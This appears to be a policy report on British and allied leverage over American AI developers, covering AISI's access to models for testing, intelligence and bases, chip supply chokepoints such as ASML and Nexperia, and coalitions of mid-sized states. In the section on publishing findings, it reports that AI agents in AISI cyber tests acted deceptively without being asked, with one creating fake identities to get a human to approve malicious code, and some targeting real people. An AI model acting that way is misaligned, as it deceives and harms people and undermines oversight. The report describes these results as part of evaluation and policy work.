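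Intelligence and bases probably matter most to Washington, but they are the hardest to use in a dispute about AI. Britain and the United States have exchanged intercepted communications since the 1940s, and now do so with Canada, Australia and New Zealand in a group called the Five Eyes. Ending the exchange would expose both countries to attacks, and Britain has the smaller intelligence service to fall back on. A threat to withhold only some intelligence is easier to believe but puts less pressure on Washington. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean because it thought American strikes on them were illegal. Washington disputed the report, and the strikes continued.

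Britain has used issue linkage, which means tying one negotiation to another, to trade bases for weapons before. In 1960 Harold Macmillan, then prime minister, let American submarines use Holy Loch in Scotland, and the United States agreed to sell Britain its planned Skybolt missile. Washington cancelled Skybolt two years later, but Macmillan then obtained Polaris missiles instead. Linking model tests to a base would risk security cooperation that Britain relies on every day in exchange for testing access it might lose again within months.

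### How AISI gets models and what it has found

Individual companies grant AISI access voluntarily, under memoranda with the government that give it no enforceable right to any particular model. AISI has advertised an annual budget of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, some of whom came from American developers.

AISI's best-known evaluation so far is of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. According to *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026), AISI was the only body outside the United States to receive early access to the Mythos models. AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of its expert-level hacking exercises. In three of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which no earlier model had managed. Nobody was defending the simulated network,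 so the result does not mean that the model could break into a well-protected company.

AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. That month, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, mentioned the test in a letter telling a parliamentary committee that AISI could still examine some of the most capable models early, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Developers' cooperation also let AISI examine non-public versions of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Indian Express.

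### Offering, withholding and publishing

AISI can offer its testing as a service. Developers get a free examination by people who can consult GCHQ's specialists, and the developers can then fix any problems before customers or criminals notice them. The US government gets a second opinion on models that its own, much smaller testing body may not have time to examine thoroughly. Burnham could turn his unconditional offer into a bargain by giving priority to developers that promise AISI a fixed number of days with each new model. That would give companies a reason to make the promise without requiring AISI to turn anyone away.

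Refusing to test a company's models would give Britain little leverage. The developer would lose some useful findings, but it could hire private testers and release the model on schedule. British officials would know less about a model that British hospitals and banks were about to use. Unless customers or insurers started requiring an AISI test, Britain would probably lose more than the developer.

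Publishing findings puts more pressure on developers because it can affect customers, investors and lawmakers. In August AISI disclosed that agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken deceptive actions during its cybersecurity tests without being asked to. The Indian Express reported that one agent created fake online identities to persuade a human to approve malicious code it had written for a live website. The attempts failed, but AISI admitted that some agents had targeted real people and organisations. The disclosure embarrassed AISI as well as the developers, and it gave any company that wanted to withhold a model a respectable reason to question AISI's own safeguards.

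Publication can also change policy at home. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) became central to Burnham's case for the Manchester Compact. According to Inc. Russia, the letter drew partly on data that OpenAI and Anthropic had shared. By August, Claude was doing most of the work on 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The average OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents that did nearly six eight-hour days' worth of work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. But many of these figures are the companies' own estimates, and a developer that dislikes how AISI uses its data can stop providing it.

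The letter also notes that pre-release testing can reveal only a limited amount, because developers increasingly use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some.

### Access that others can withdraw

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations on 1 September without giving it to AISI. This was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment in August of the risk of losing access to new models, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to keep the model from them, but they could not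 confirm it.

Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A US official, quoted in Mint, said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". The aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. AISI had nonetheless tested Astra before its release, so either the policy was newer than the official implied or it allowed British testing after the American review.

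In October the administration dropped the request, and AISI began evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan had lobbied for the change. He also credited a meeting hosted by King Charles with starting the necessary conversations, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to more than one company's model, so it is hard to tell how far Narayan restored lost access rather than preventing its loss.

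The episode suggests that the US government sees AISI partly as a foreign recipient of dangerous technology. The government wanted to fix its own systems first and was willing to do without British findings in the meantime. That is a reasonable security policy, but it means the United States can offer access as a reward for good behaviour and withdraw it as a punishment.

Valuable access can therefore make Britain more cautious. Suppose ministers value a year of access at 100 units and signing an international statement at 3. They should refuse to sign if signing would raise the chance of losing that access by more than 3 percentage points. If access becomes twice as valuable, the limit falls to 1.5 points. This can happen without a threat from Washington, because ministers can weigh the risk themselves.

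Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, thinks AISI's special access to American models influenced Britain's decision not to sign the Nordic-led call for control of frontier AI in September. LBC quoted him as saying that this access was one reason ministers would want to stay "in lock step" with Washington. Jones also said that he saw no reason why Britain couldn't sign, and he urged the government to do so and then help to agree with Washington on how to apply the call. Burnham gave a different account, saying that Britain would act as an "honest broker" and that its G20 plan would bring together initiatives such as Norway's.

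Jones's explanation fits the timing. The call came out on 21 September, when AISI still lacked access to Mythos 5.1 and Narayan had not yet won the October reversal. But Burnham was also about to meet Trump for the first time and to ask the whole G20 for an agreement, so he had reasons to avoid a confrontation even without AISI. Canada signed despite its close security ties with the United States, although it had less access to models to lose. As a former minister, Jones knows how ministers think about such decisions, but he had left office by then, and no published document confirms his account.

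The same caution may affect legislation. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to the Commons business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". That wording avoided a quarrel with developers while he was negotiating for access to their models, and set them no deadline.

### The infrastructure partnership and help for other states

On 22 September Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical national infrastructure, including shipping lanes and airspace. It brings together a British military taskforce and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, but not AISI. The taskforce, set up in June, reports to the head of the armed forces and has £100 million to help the forces adopt AI and autonomous systems faster, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Rapid AI Delivery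 Taskforce (TF RAID)*.

Few details of the partnership have been published. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) found no timetable, spending commitment or list of projects. The partnership also does not seem to have protected AISI, because news of the White House's request to hold models back came out within days of Burnham's speech. ABC Color reported that he had described AISI in that speech as working side by side with the United States and the leading laboratories.

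Joint defence work could still help Britain in negotiations. Armed forces that share software and data cannot easily separate, so Britain could ask for guaranteed access to the underlying models as a condition of building systems together. It would have to ask early, because once British radar operators or warships depend on an American model, Britain has more to lose if the supplier withdraws it.

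AISI's help for other countries is further along. When its test of Mythos Preview attracted attention in April, then technology secretary Liz Kendall said many governments wanted to learn from it, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* explains that in May AISI agreed to share findings with Australia's testing institute and make staff exchanges possible. The October agreement with Canada adds the use of Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer. Burnham's November offer to share AISI's expertise with other countries goes further because it is not limited to close allies.

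AISI can teach these countries how to test models, but it probably can't give them models to test. Developers decide who receives their models, and the White House, which hesitated to let AISI have them, is unlikely to want a dozen more governments to get copies. Training other countries also takes staff away from testing. Sending two specialists to each of ten countries would occupy a fifth of a technical staff of 100.

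Britain still gains from helping, because governments that have learned AISI's methods are more likely to support them at the G20, and developers would find it harder to dismiss a test that many countries use. Kendall insisted that working with other countries would not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States. That claim is easier to defend while the countries cooperate on test methods than it would be if they made joint demands on American companies.

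### Specialising in verification

Tom Milton, who runs the Sheffield company Amodo, wants Britain to become the leading developer of tools for verifying AI agreements. Such tools could let inspectors check whether a data centre is training a new model or only running an existing one, without seeing its owner's secrets. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, he estimates that total spending so far on technical verification research for international agreements is less than £15 million, and that only about 15 engineers worldwide work on it full time. On those figures, a £10 million project would put Britain at the front of the field. Milton acknowledges that Amodo would benefit from the policy.

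He suggests that AISI begin by reviewing existing projects, including his company's. AISI's testers could try to disguise a training run as ordinary use and see whether the tool detects it. AISI could then fund other groups, create its own verification team and run joint experiments with companies and foreign governments in British data centres. Nuclear arms control offers a precedent. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites to see whether their instruments could check compliance with a treaty limit. Around the same time, Britain ran mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites.

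The proposal is attractive partly because it is cheap. Its £10 million cost is 2 per cent of the £500 million that the latest Budget provides for AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services. Much of the work could also continue without access to the newest American models. There is some demand for the work too. In July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support the development of tools for deliberately pacing AI progress.

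But Milton compares verification with the Netherlands' hold over chip-making machines through the company ASML, which overstates the leverage Britain would gain. ASML can refuse to sell a machine that no other company knows how to build. Two rivals will trust a verification tool only if both can examine how it works, which may also let them copy it. China might also distrust a tool designed with help from GCHQ, although joint experiments could reduce that problem.

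Britain would be more likely to gain influence over the content of an agreement. Specialists who know what inspectors can measure can tell negotiators which clauses are enforceable and propose alternatives to the rest. Their advice would be valuable if the superpowers decided to limit development, but much less so if they never did. From 2007, British and Norwegian scientists developed ways to confirm that a nuclear warhead had been dismantled without revealing its design, but no treaty has yet used them. At this price, the investment is worth making even if the chance of an agreement is small, but it will not put much pressure on Washington before November 2027.

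### What Macmillan got for Christmas Island

In 1961 Britain controlled a site that the United States wanted for testing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had resumed nuclear tests that September after a pause of almost three years, and President John F. Kennedy's advisers wanted to test in the atmosphere again. Tests of large bombs in Nevada would have spread fallout over Americans. The old sites at Bikini and Enewetak were politically awkward because the United States administered the islands on behalf of the United Nations. Christmas Island, a British-run Pacific atoll that is now part of Kiribati, already had an airfield and other facilities from Britain's own hydrogen bomb tests.

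Macmillan wanted a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy asked him for the island when they met in Bermuda in December 1961. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to Kennedy, recounts in *A Thousand Days* (1965) that Macmillan was willing to provide it but pleaded for another attempt at disarmament first, and followed this with a long letter in January. He didn't make a signed test ban a condition for providing the island, and could hardly have done so, because the Soviet Union would have had to sign it too.

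On 8 February 1962 the two governments announced that Britain would make the island available. They also promised a new effort at the disarmament conference about to open in Geneva, and Kennedy and Macmillan wrote jointly to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about it. At the same time Britain announced that it would test a nuclear device underground in Nevada, which it did on 1 March. The next day Kennedy said that American atmospheric tests would begin in late April unless the Soviet Union agreed to a ban first. It did not, and between 25 April and 11 July the United States exploded 24 devices near the island.

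Britain obtained a test site and a joint diplomatic initiative, and the Soviet Union had several weeks in which it could have stopped the tests by signing a treaty. Britain had asked separately for the use of Nevada the previous autumn, so it might have got the site anyway. Britain did not prevent the American tests. In August 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned all tests except those underground, but the Cuban missile crisis had changed the politics by then. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, credited Macmillan's persistence in his 1981 account. The historian Kendrick Oliver has been more sceptical about Macmillan's influence on American policy, and neither view implies that the United States signed the treaty in return for the island.

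Macmillan's position had the same weakness as Burnham's. Britain relied on American nuclear information and expected to buy Skybolt, so it might have lost more by refusing than the island was worth. The United States could also test elsewhere, and in October 1962 it dropped more bombs near Johnston Island, an American atoll in the Pacific. Macmillan did best when he asked for things that Kennedy could provide on his own and fairly soon, such as the use of the Nevada test site or a joint letter. The closest equivalent today would be a written undertaking from the White House about AISI's access. Burnham would be better placed to get one if he asked before giving Washington something it wanted, because Britain had little leverage over Kennedy once the tests were under way.

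### Could Washington do without AISI?

The United States could replace most of what AISI does. Raising the American testing body's budget from about $10 million a year to AISI's level would cost around $70 million, or 0.14 per cent of the revenue of a developer with $50 billion in sales. Finding qualified testers would be harder than finding the money, but many of them already work in the United States, and American intelligence agencies know at least as much about cyberattacks as GCHQ. A determined administration could probably match AISI within a year or two. Losing AISI would still matter until then, because testers would find fewer weaknesses before release, but the White House was prepared to accept that in September.

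American testers would find it harder to replace AISI's credibility abroad. Other G20 members may not accept an American agency's assurance that an American company's model is safe, especially if the White House has said that it only wants to encourage the technology. A British test would carry more weight if AISI can publish bad results without losing its access. AISI published bad results in August and was testing new American models again by October, which is encouraging. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 within a month of that publication, but more likely because the White House had asked it to than because it was annoyed at AISI.

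Britain cannot believably threaten to end model tests, or to restrict intelligence sharing or access to bases, in a dispute about AI. Ending tests would leave it unaware of new risks, and the other restrictions would damage its own defence. Publishing test findings is a more believable threat because it would do Britain little harm, and AISI has shown that it is willing to publish. The main risk is that developers would share less next time.

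AISI's expertise will lose value quickly if it loses access to new models, because tests designed for one generation become too easy for the next. Other countries will also learn its methods, which is partly what Britain wants. Bases and intelligence will probably stay valuable for decades, though ministers are unlikely to use them in bargaining over AI.

Security cooperation can best support a demand for testing before release. Washington says it wants to secure its own systems first, which leaves room for a compromise. If developers handed over each model 30 days before release, American testers could have sole access for the first 14 days and AISI could have access for the remaining 16. The White House would promise in writing to give notice before changing the arrangement. The United States would face little more than a short delay to some releases, and Britain would no longer have to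 renegotiate access for each model.

Britain could also ask developers to report incidents to AISI in exchange for confidential help in investigating them. AISI's testing would also make Britain's proposed standards more credible. AISI could provide the evaluators for independent verification, but someone else would have to stop a developer that failed. Security cooperation with Britain is unlikely to persuade Washington to limit AI development, although verification tools would make a limit easier to accept if the superpowers ever wanted one.

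## Using chip supply

American developers could manage without British customers or testers, but their chips come from a supply chain that runs through several mid-sized states. Some of these states hold a chokepoint, a stage with so few suppliers that one of them could halt the rest of the chain by withholding its product. Such a government could in theory demand almost anything, including limits on AI development. The Netherlands has one of the strongest chokepoints but has used it mainly at the request of the US government.

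### How companies make an AI chip

Nvidia, Google and Amazon design AI chips and pay a factory to make them. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's chips provide more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and that Google's and Amazon's provide most of the rest.

The factory prints the design onto silicon discs called wafers by lithography, in which a machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. Printing the finest patterns requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Zeiss in Germany makes the mirrors for these machines, and Japanese companies make nearly all the photoresist for them. ASML also sells older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print coarser patterns.

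Most chip designers use TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips only for other companies. It had 72.5 per cent of this contract market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) puts Samsung second with 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC third with 5.4 per cent. These figures include simple chips, and TSMC's share of the most advanced ones is higher. In packaging, the last stage, a company joins the processor to stacks of very fast memory.

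| Stage | Leading supplier | Home | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | United States | Over 60% of AI computing capacity |
| Lithography | ASML | Netherlands | All EUV machines |
| Optics | Zeiss | Germany | All mirrors for EUV machines |
| Materials | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu | Japan | Nearly all EUV photoresist |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | 72.5% of contract chipmaking |
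| Memory | SK hynix | South Korea | Over half of high-bandwidth memory in 2025 |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Most packaging of advanced AI chips |

### What Britain holds, and who controls it

No British company leads any of these stages, but several supply them. A company's location determines which country's law covers its staff and buildings, its owner decides where to invest, and whoever controls it can stop a sale. For British chip companies, location, ownership and control are often split between countries.

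| Asset | Location | Owner | Who could stop a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm's processor designs | Cambridge | Mostly SoftBank, Japan | Arm; British and American licensing officials |
| Edwards' vacuum pumps | Head office in Sussex, many factories abroad | Atlas Copco, Sweden | Atlas Copco; governments where the factories are |
| Newport chip factory | South Wales | Vishay, United States | Vishay; British licensing officials |
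| Octric's gallium arsenide chips | County Durham | Ministry of Defence | The British government |
| Fractile's and OLIX's chips | London | Mainly private investors | The companies; British and probably American officials |

Nvidia, Amazon and Google use Arm's designs in the general-purpose processors that work beside their AI chips. In 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm would not sell its most advanced designs to the Chinese company Alibaba, because it expected Britain and the United States to refuse export licences. Britain therefore has some legal power over Arm, but in that case it agreed with the United States. Britain would find it harder to hurt American customers, because they could keep using designs they had already licensed while they moved future products to RISC-V, a free alternative.

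Edwards' pumps keep air out of chipmaking machines, but Japan's Ebara sells similar ones. Octric makes compound semiconductors, which combine elements such as gallium and arsenic. These materials are useful in radar and in the lasers that carry data between computers, but AI chips don't use them for calculations.

Fractile and OLIX are more relevant to AI because they design chips for inference, which means running a finished model. Cavanaugh and Singer suggest that Britain could offer such companies' products to the United States and China in return for their AI. But neither firm has a large share of the market yet, and both would need a foreign factory to make advanced chips in volume.

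Britain could also lose its chip companies to foreign buyers. Chatham House calls Google's purchase of DeepMind a cautionary tale and advises mid-sized states to block foreign takeovers of strategic AI companies. Japan's SoftBank bought Graphcore, an AI chip designer in Bristol, in 2024. Ministers can intervene, and in November 2022 they ordered Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, to sell at least 86 per cent of its Newport chip factory. Vishay, an American company, bought the factory in 2024, so it remained in foreign hands.

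### Weaponized interdependence and the foreign direct product rule

In their 2019 article "Weaponized Interdependence", the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how states use networks to coerce each other. They argued that global networks often grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by connecting to the busiest ones. A state with authority over a hub can collect information about everyone who uses it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

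The United States has done both through SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials obtained SWIFT's data to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with EU sanctions, while Congress was threatening sanctions of its own. Belgium hosted SWIFT but didn't decide how to use it. Farrell and Newman stress that a state needs suitable laws and institutions as well as a hub to gain this kind of power.

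The United States can restrict sales of chips made abroad through its foreign direct product rule. The rule applies to products made with certain American technology or software, or in a factory that relies on American equipment. A foreign company needs an American licence to supply these products to any buyer or destination that the US Commerce Department restricts. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the rule can cover nearly every advanced chip. The Trump administration used it against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. The Commerce Department later extended the rule to chipmaking machines but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had similar controls of their own.

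The rule lets Washington stop a Dutch company from selling to China but not force it to sell to America, so the Dutch government could still refuse ASML a licence to supply American factories. However, ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego. If the US government responded by blocking their export, ASML would struggle to build new machines for anyone.

### ASML's exports to China

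In 2018 ASML had a Dutch licence to send an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. The machine contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale under the rules of the time. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an Amuse on X column that favours leaving such decisions to Trump, secretary of state Mike Pompeo raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. The Dutch also saw an American intelligence assessment. The licence lapsed in 2019, and the machine was never shipped to China.

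The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since then, and the best DUV machines since 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. In September 2024 it took over the licensing of two more DUV models that Washington already restricted. According to Techzine's *Dutch government 'harmonizes' ASML restrictions with US*, this was likely to change little for ASML. The Dutch trade minister said she was acting for Dutch security, so the government may have agreed with some of the policy. Nothing suggests that it asked for a say over American AI in return.

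The controls slowed China but did not stop it. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. SMIC uses such machines to make AI processors for Huawei. Industry insiders think only about 40 per cent of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80 per cent.

The MATCH Act, an April 2026 bill in Congress, would press the Dutch to go further. It would require allies to restrict the sale of most remaining DUV machines to China and the servicing of machines at certain Chinese factories. The Senate version gives allies 150 days to comply, with one possible extension of up to 90 days, and the House version gives them 240 days. If they refused, the United States would impose the restrictions itself.

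The Dutch government has rejected the proposed US MATCH Act as a breach of its sovereignty, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

These objections have not stopped the bill. In early December its supporters won the consent of the last committee chairman they needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, although it had not yet voted on this one. The Netherlands, which has the world's only supplier of EUV machines, is trying to persuade Washington to leave it some discretion over older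 chipmaking machines. Its prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

### The seizure of control at Nexperia

The Dutch government used its powers more forcefully in September 2025, when it intervened at Nexperia, which makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. It feared that Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, would move technology, money and production abroad. A Dutch court then suspended Nexperia's chief executive and put Wingtech's voting rights under independent management.

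American policy also played a part. According to court records, American officials told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to avoid a planned export rule. The Dutch minister responsible denied acting under American pressure.

China answered in early October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged most of the company's chips. Within weeks, carmakers around the world ran short (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). After talks, China let supplies resume, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order, about seven weeks after issuing it. The Netherlands had authority over Nexperia's head office but not over the Chinese factories that carmakers depended on. Britain didn't risk the same response with its order over Newport, because that factory was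 in Wales.

Wingtech has still not regained control of Nexperia. In August 2026 a Chinese court froze up to 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets (The Standard, *Chinese court freezes 2.14 bln yuan of Nexperia assets in Wingtech*, 2026). In November a Dutch court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million, and Wingtech said it would appeal (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*). The officials the Dutch court appointed are now looking for investors (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

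Both sides have suffered badly. Wingtech's sales in the first half of 2026 were more than 90 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*. Nexperia lost control of its Chinese operations, which are now testing local suppliers to replace the company's European wafers.

### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that coordinate AI supply chains to depend less on China. Britain is a member. The Netherlands attended the launch but signed only on 23 June 2026, alongside the European Commission, while the Dutch trade minister was in Washington to argue against the MATCH Act. Gore-Langton reports that the Dutch government hoped to look like a reliable partner whose existing restrictions were enough. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes similar tactics in South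 Korea, Singapore and India, which delay commitments and align selectively to keep room for manoeuvre between the superpowers. The Dutch tactics have not kept the MATCH Act out of the defence package.

On 15 November Britain, the United States and eight other countries signed a further declaration in San Francisco. They promised to cooperate in protecting sensitive technology and resisting economic coercion, and planned five working groups, according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). A US official expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to UA.News' *US and nine countries sign declaration on AI supply chain security*.

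Pax Silica makes it harder for a member to threaten American developers, because carrying out the threat would disrupt a supply chain the member has promised to protect. But one of the planned working groups covers AI security and resilience, and Britain could ask that group to share reports of AI incidents. Sharing them would help protect the data centres and power grids the members say they care about.

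### How long a cut-off takes to bite

How soon a developer would suffer depends on what the supplier withholds. A shortage of finished chips can cause trouble within weeks, as it did for Nexperia's customers, but they needed new chips for every car. An AI developer can keep using the chips already in its data centres for years.

Withholding materials might stop a chip factory within months if it could not find another source. In July 2019 Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. Samsung and SK hynix kept their factories running by using their stocks and finding other suppliers. South Korea began to make more of the materials itself, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

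A ban on new lithography machines takes longer to have an effect, because existing factories can keep producing chips. According to IO+, two Chinese memory companies have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. A ban on servicing would affect machines already in use. IO+ reports that Chinese factories would produce fewer working chips within 12 to 18 months of such a ban, but it gives no source. A lithography expert told Hindustan Times that a Chinese company could hire ASML's local engineers and take ASML machines apart to learn how they work. This might delay the fall in output.

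If the Dutch government stopped ASML from servicing TSMC's machines this month, and TSMC's factories deteriorated at the same rate as the Chinese ones, chip output would start to suffer between December 2027 and June 2028, after the Manchester summit. ASML would lose service income immediately, and the US government would have about a year to retaliate before American developers ran short of chips. Developers could react as soon as they heard of the ban, but they might respond largely by buying up chips and demanding American help.

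AI progress is fast compared with these delays. Claude's share of Anthropic's research, for example, grew between February and August. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also estimated in May that the world already had the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. Five American companies owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to separate Epoch AI data. Frontier developers use only a minority of the total, so they could grow for some time by taking capacity from other users.

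Even a complete halt to chip production would not stop progress. Computing capacity has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, so a year without new chips would leave the world with 20 million H100-equivalents instead of 66 million. Developers would still find ways to do more with the same chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of this yearly efficiency gain that range from a factor of three, used by Scher and colleagues, to a factor of 60.

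If the low estimate is right, what developers can do with the world's chips now grows about tenfold a year (3.3 × 3), doubling every 3.6 months. Without new chips it would triple each year, doubling every 7.6 months, or about half as fast. If the high estimate is right, the doubling time would lengthen only from 1.6 months to 2.0. These figures assume that researchers would improve their methods just as quickly without new chips. They probably wouldn't, because they need computing power for experiments, so the slowdown could be larger. Halving the speed would still slow progress far more than Britain could with its market or its testers.

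### Would a supplier ever use this power?

Chatham House recommends that mid-sized states specialise in one part of the AI supply chain, become indispensable there and trade what they make for guaranteed access to advanced models. It describes ASML as a bargaining chip for the Netherlands. Leicht agrees that countries with large positions in the chip supply chain have "real leverage" but says that using it would be "economically suicidal". He fears that these countries might try to halt AI development anyway if the next few years go badly enough for them.

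The figures for a full Dutch cut-off support him. Bakolia's *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* reports that ASML expects sales of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, about 20 per cent of them in China. A cut-off aimed at American developers would have to include the Taiwanese and Korean factories that supply them. If ASML stopped selling to everyone outside China, it would lose about €36 billion a year in sales, equivalent to 3 per cent of Dutch output of roughly €1.2 trillion. Foreign suppliers such as Zeiss would bear part of that loss. The United States might lose more money, but its economy is over 20 times as large, so it could absorb the loss more easily.

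A government could also use a chokepoint in ways that harm its own country much less than a cut-off would. The Dutch government, for example, could favour factories that agree to record who buys their AI chips when it licenses ASML's machines. If it delayed one customer's licence, ASML could probably sell that machine to someone else, because it can't make machines fast enough to meet demand. The factories' records would put little pressure on any developer, but they would help governments know where new computing power was going, which resembles Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than chips already sold, because so few factories make them.

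The power to cut off supply can also matter if nobody uses it. A country that expects to lose its industries and independence to American AI has less to lose from a cut-off, so its threat is more believable. Washington therefore has some reason to keep its suppliers from becoming desperate, perhaps by guaranteeing them access to frontier models. This helps protect the Netherlands, but a government can't easily use it to demand safety rules in ordinary times.

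### What Dutch and British chip supply can obtain

The Netherlands could seriously harm American AI developers by cutting off ASML's exports, though only after a year or more. Doing so would hurt the Dutch too much, and the government has given no sign that it would. It has restricted ASML's exports only to China, and it suspended its order at Nexperia within weeks. ASML's lead in EUV machines should last for years, but every new restriction encourages China to build its own. According to an estimate in Hindustan Times, Chinese toolmakers now win more than 25 per cent of their home market for chipmaking equipment, compared with less than 10 per cent in 2021.

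The Dutch would do better to offer Washington a trade. Washington wants tighter limits on DUV sales and servicing in China, and Jetten could agree to some of them in return for a written promise that European testers will receive new American models before release. This offer will be worth much less if Congress passes the MATCH Act, because the United States could then impose the limits anyway. Jetten will probably use his bargaining power to protect ASML's Chinese sales instead, since ASML's finance chief thinks a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. The Netherlands could also support independent verification by sharing records of where ASML's machines go. Limits on AI development would require those records too, but the Netherlands can't impose such limits on the superpowers by itself.

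British chip supply fails the first test. Developers could replace Edwards' pumps and, given time, Arm's designs, and they don't yet depend on Fractile or OLIX. Arm's designs will probably remain valuable for some time, but RISC-V is improving. Ministers are also unlikely to restrict Arm because, like Google DeepMind, it might respond by moving its work abroad.

British chip supply can't secure any of the five levels of demand on its own. Britain can reasonably use its place in Pax Silica to seek, at most, an exchange of incident reports, which members might accept for their own protection. Britain could also stop foreign companies from buying Fractile or OLIX, but this would give it leverage only if American developers came to use one of them as a supplier and could not easily replace it.

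## Forming a coalition of mid-sized states

Britain's market is too small to influence American developers much, and a Dutch export ban would hurt the Dutch too much to be credible. Either country could exert more pressure as part of a coalition. In the earlier market example, a developer that lost all the profit it would have made during a delay would postpone a worldwide release by 5 to 15 days to keep its British customers, but by 110 days to keep customers in a coalition that accounted for 30 per cent of its sales. Companies in each member state would also object less to losing access to a model if their competitors in neighbouring countries had lost it too.

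Supplier countries in a coalition could share losses. A group that included the Netherlands, Germany and Japan would cover the machines, mirrors and photoresist used to make advanced chips, and its other members could compensate the Dutch machine maker ASML for lost sales. A larger group is also harder to dismiss, because the American complaint that safety rules are European imports is less convincing when Kenya, Singapore and Canada use the same test.

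Larger groups are slower, though, and usually agree on less. Suppose each government has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a demanding clause, and each decides independently. The chance that all of them accept it is 74 per cent in a group of six, but only 36 per cent in a group of twenty. When a government refuses, negotiators have to weaken the clause until the most reluctant government can sign, or go ahead without that government.

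### The September call and the Paris declaration

Finland and Norway tried to assemble a broad group. The Finnish president's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, has 22 signatories from twenty countries and the European Commission. The countries include Australia, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. The Jakarta Post noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing. Britain may have stayed out partly to protect AISI's access to American models.

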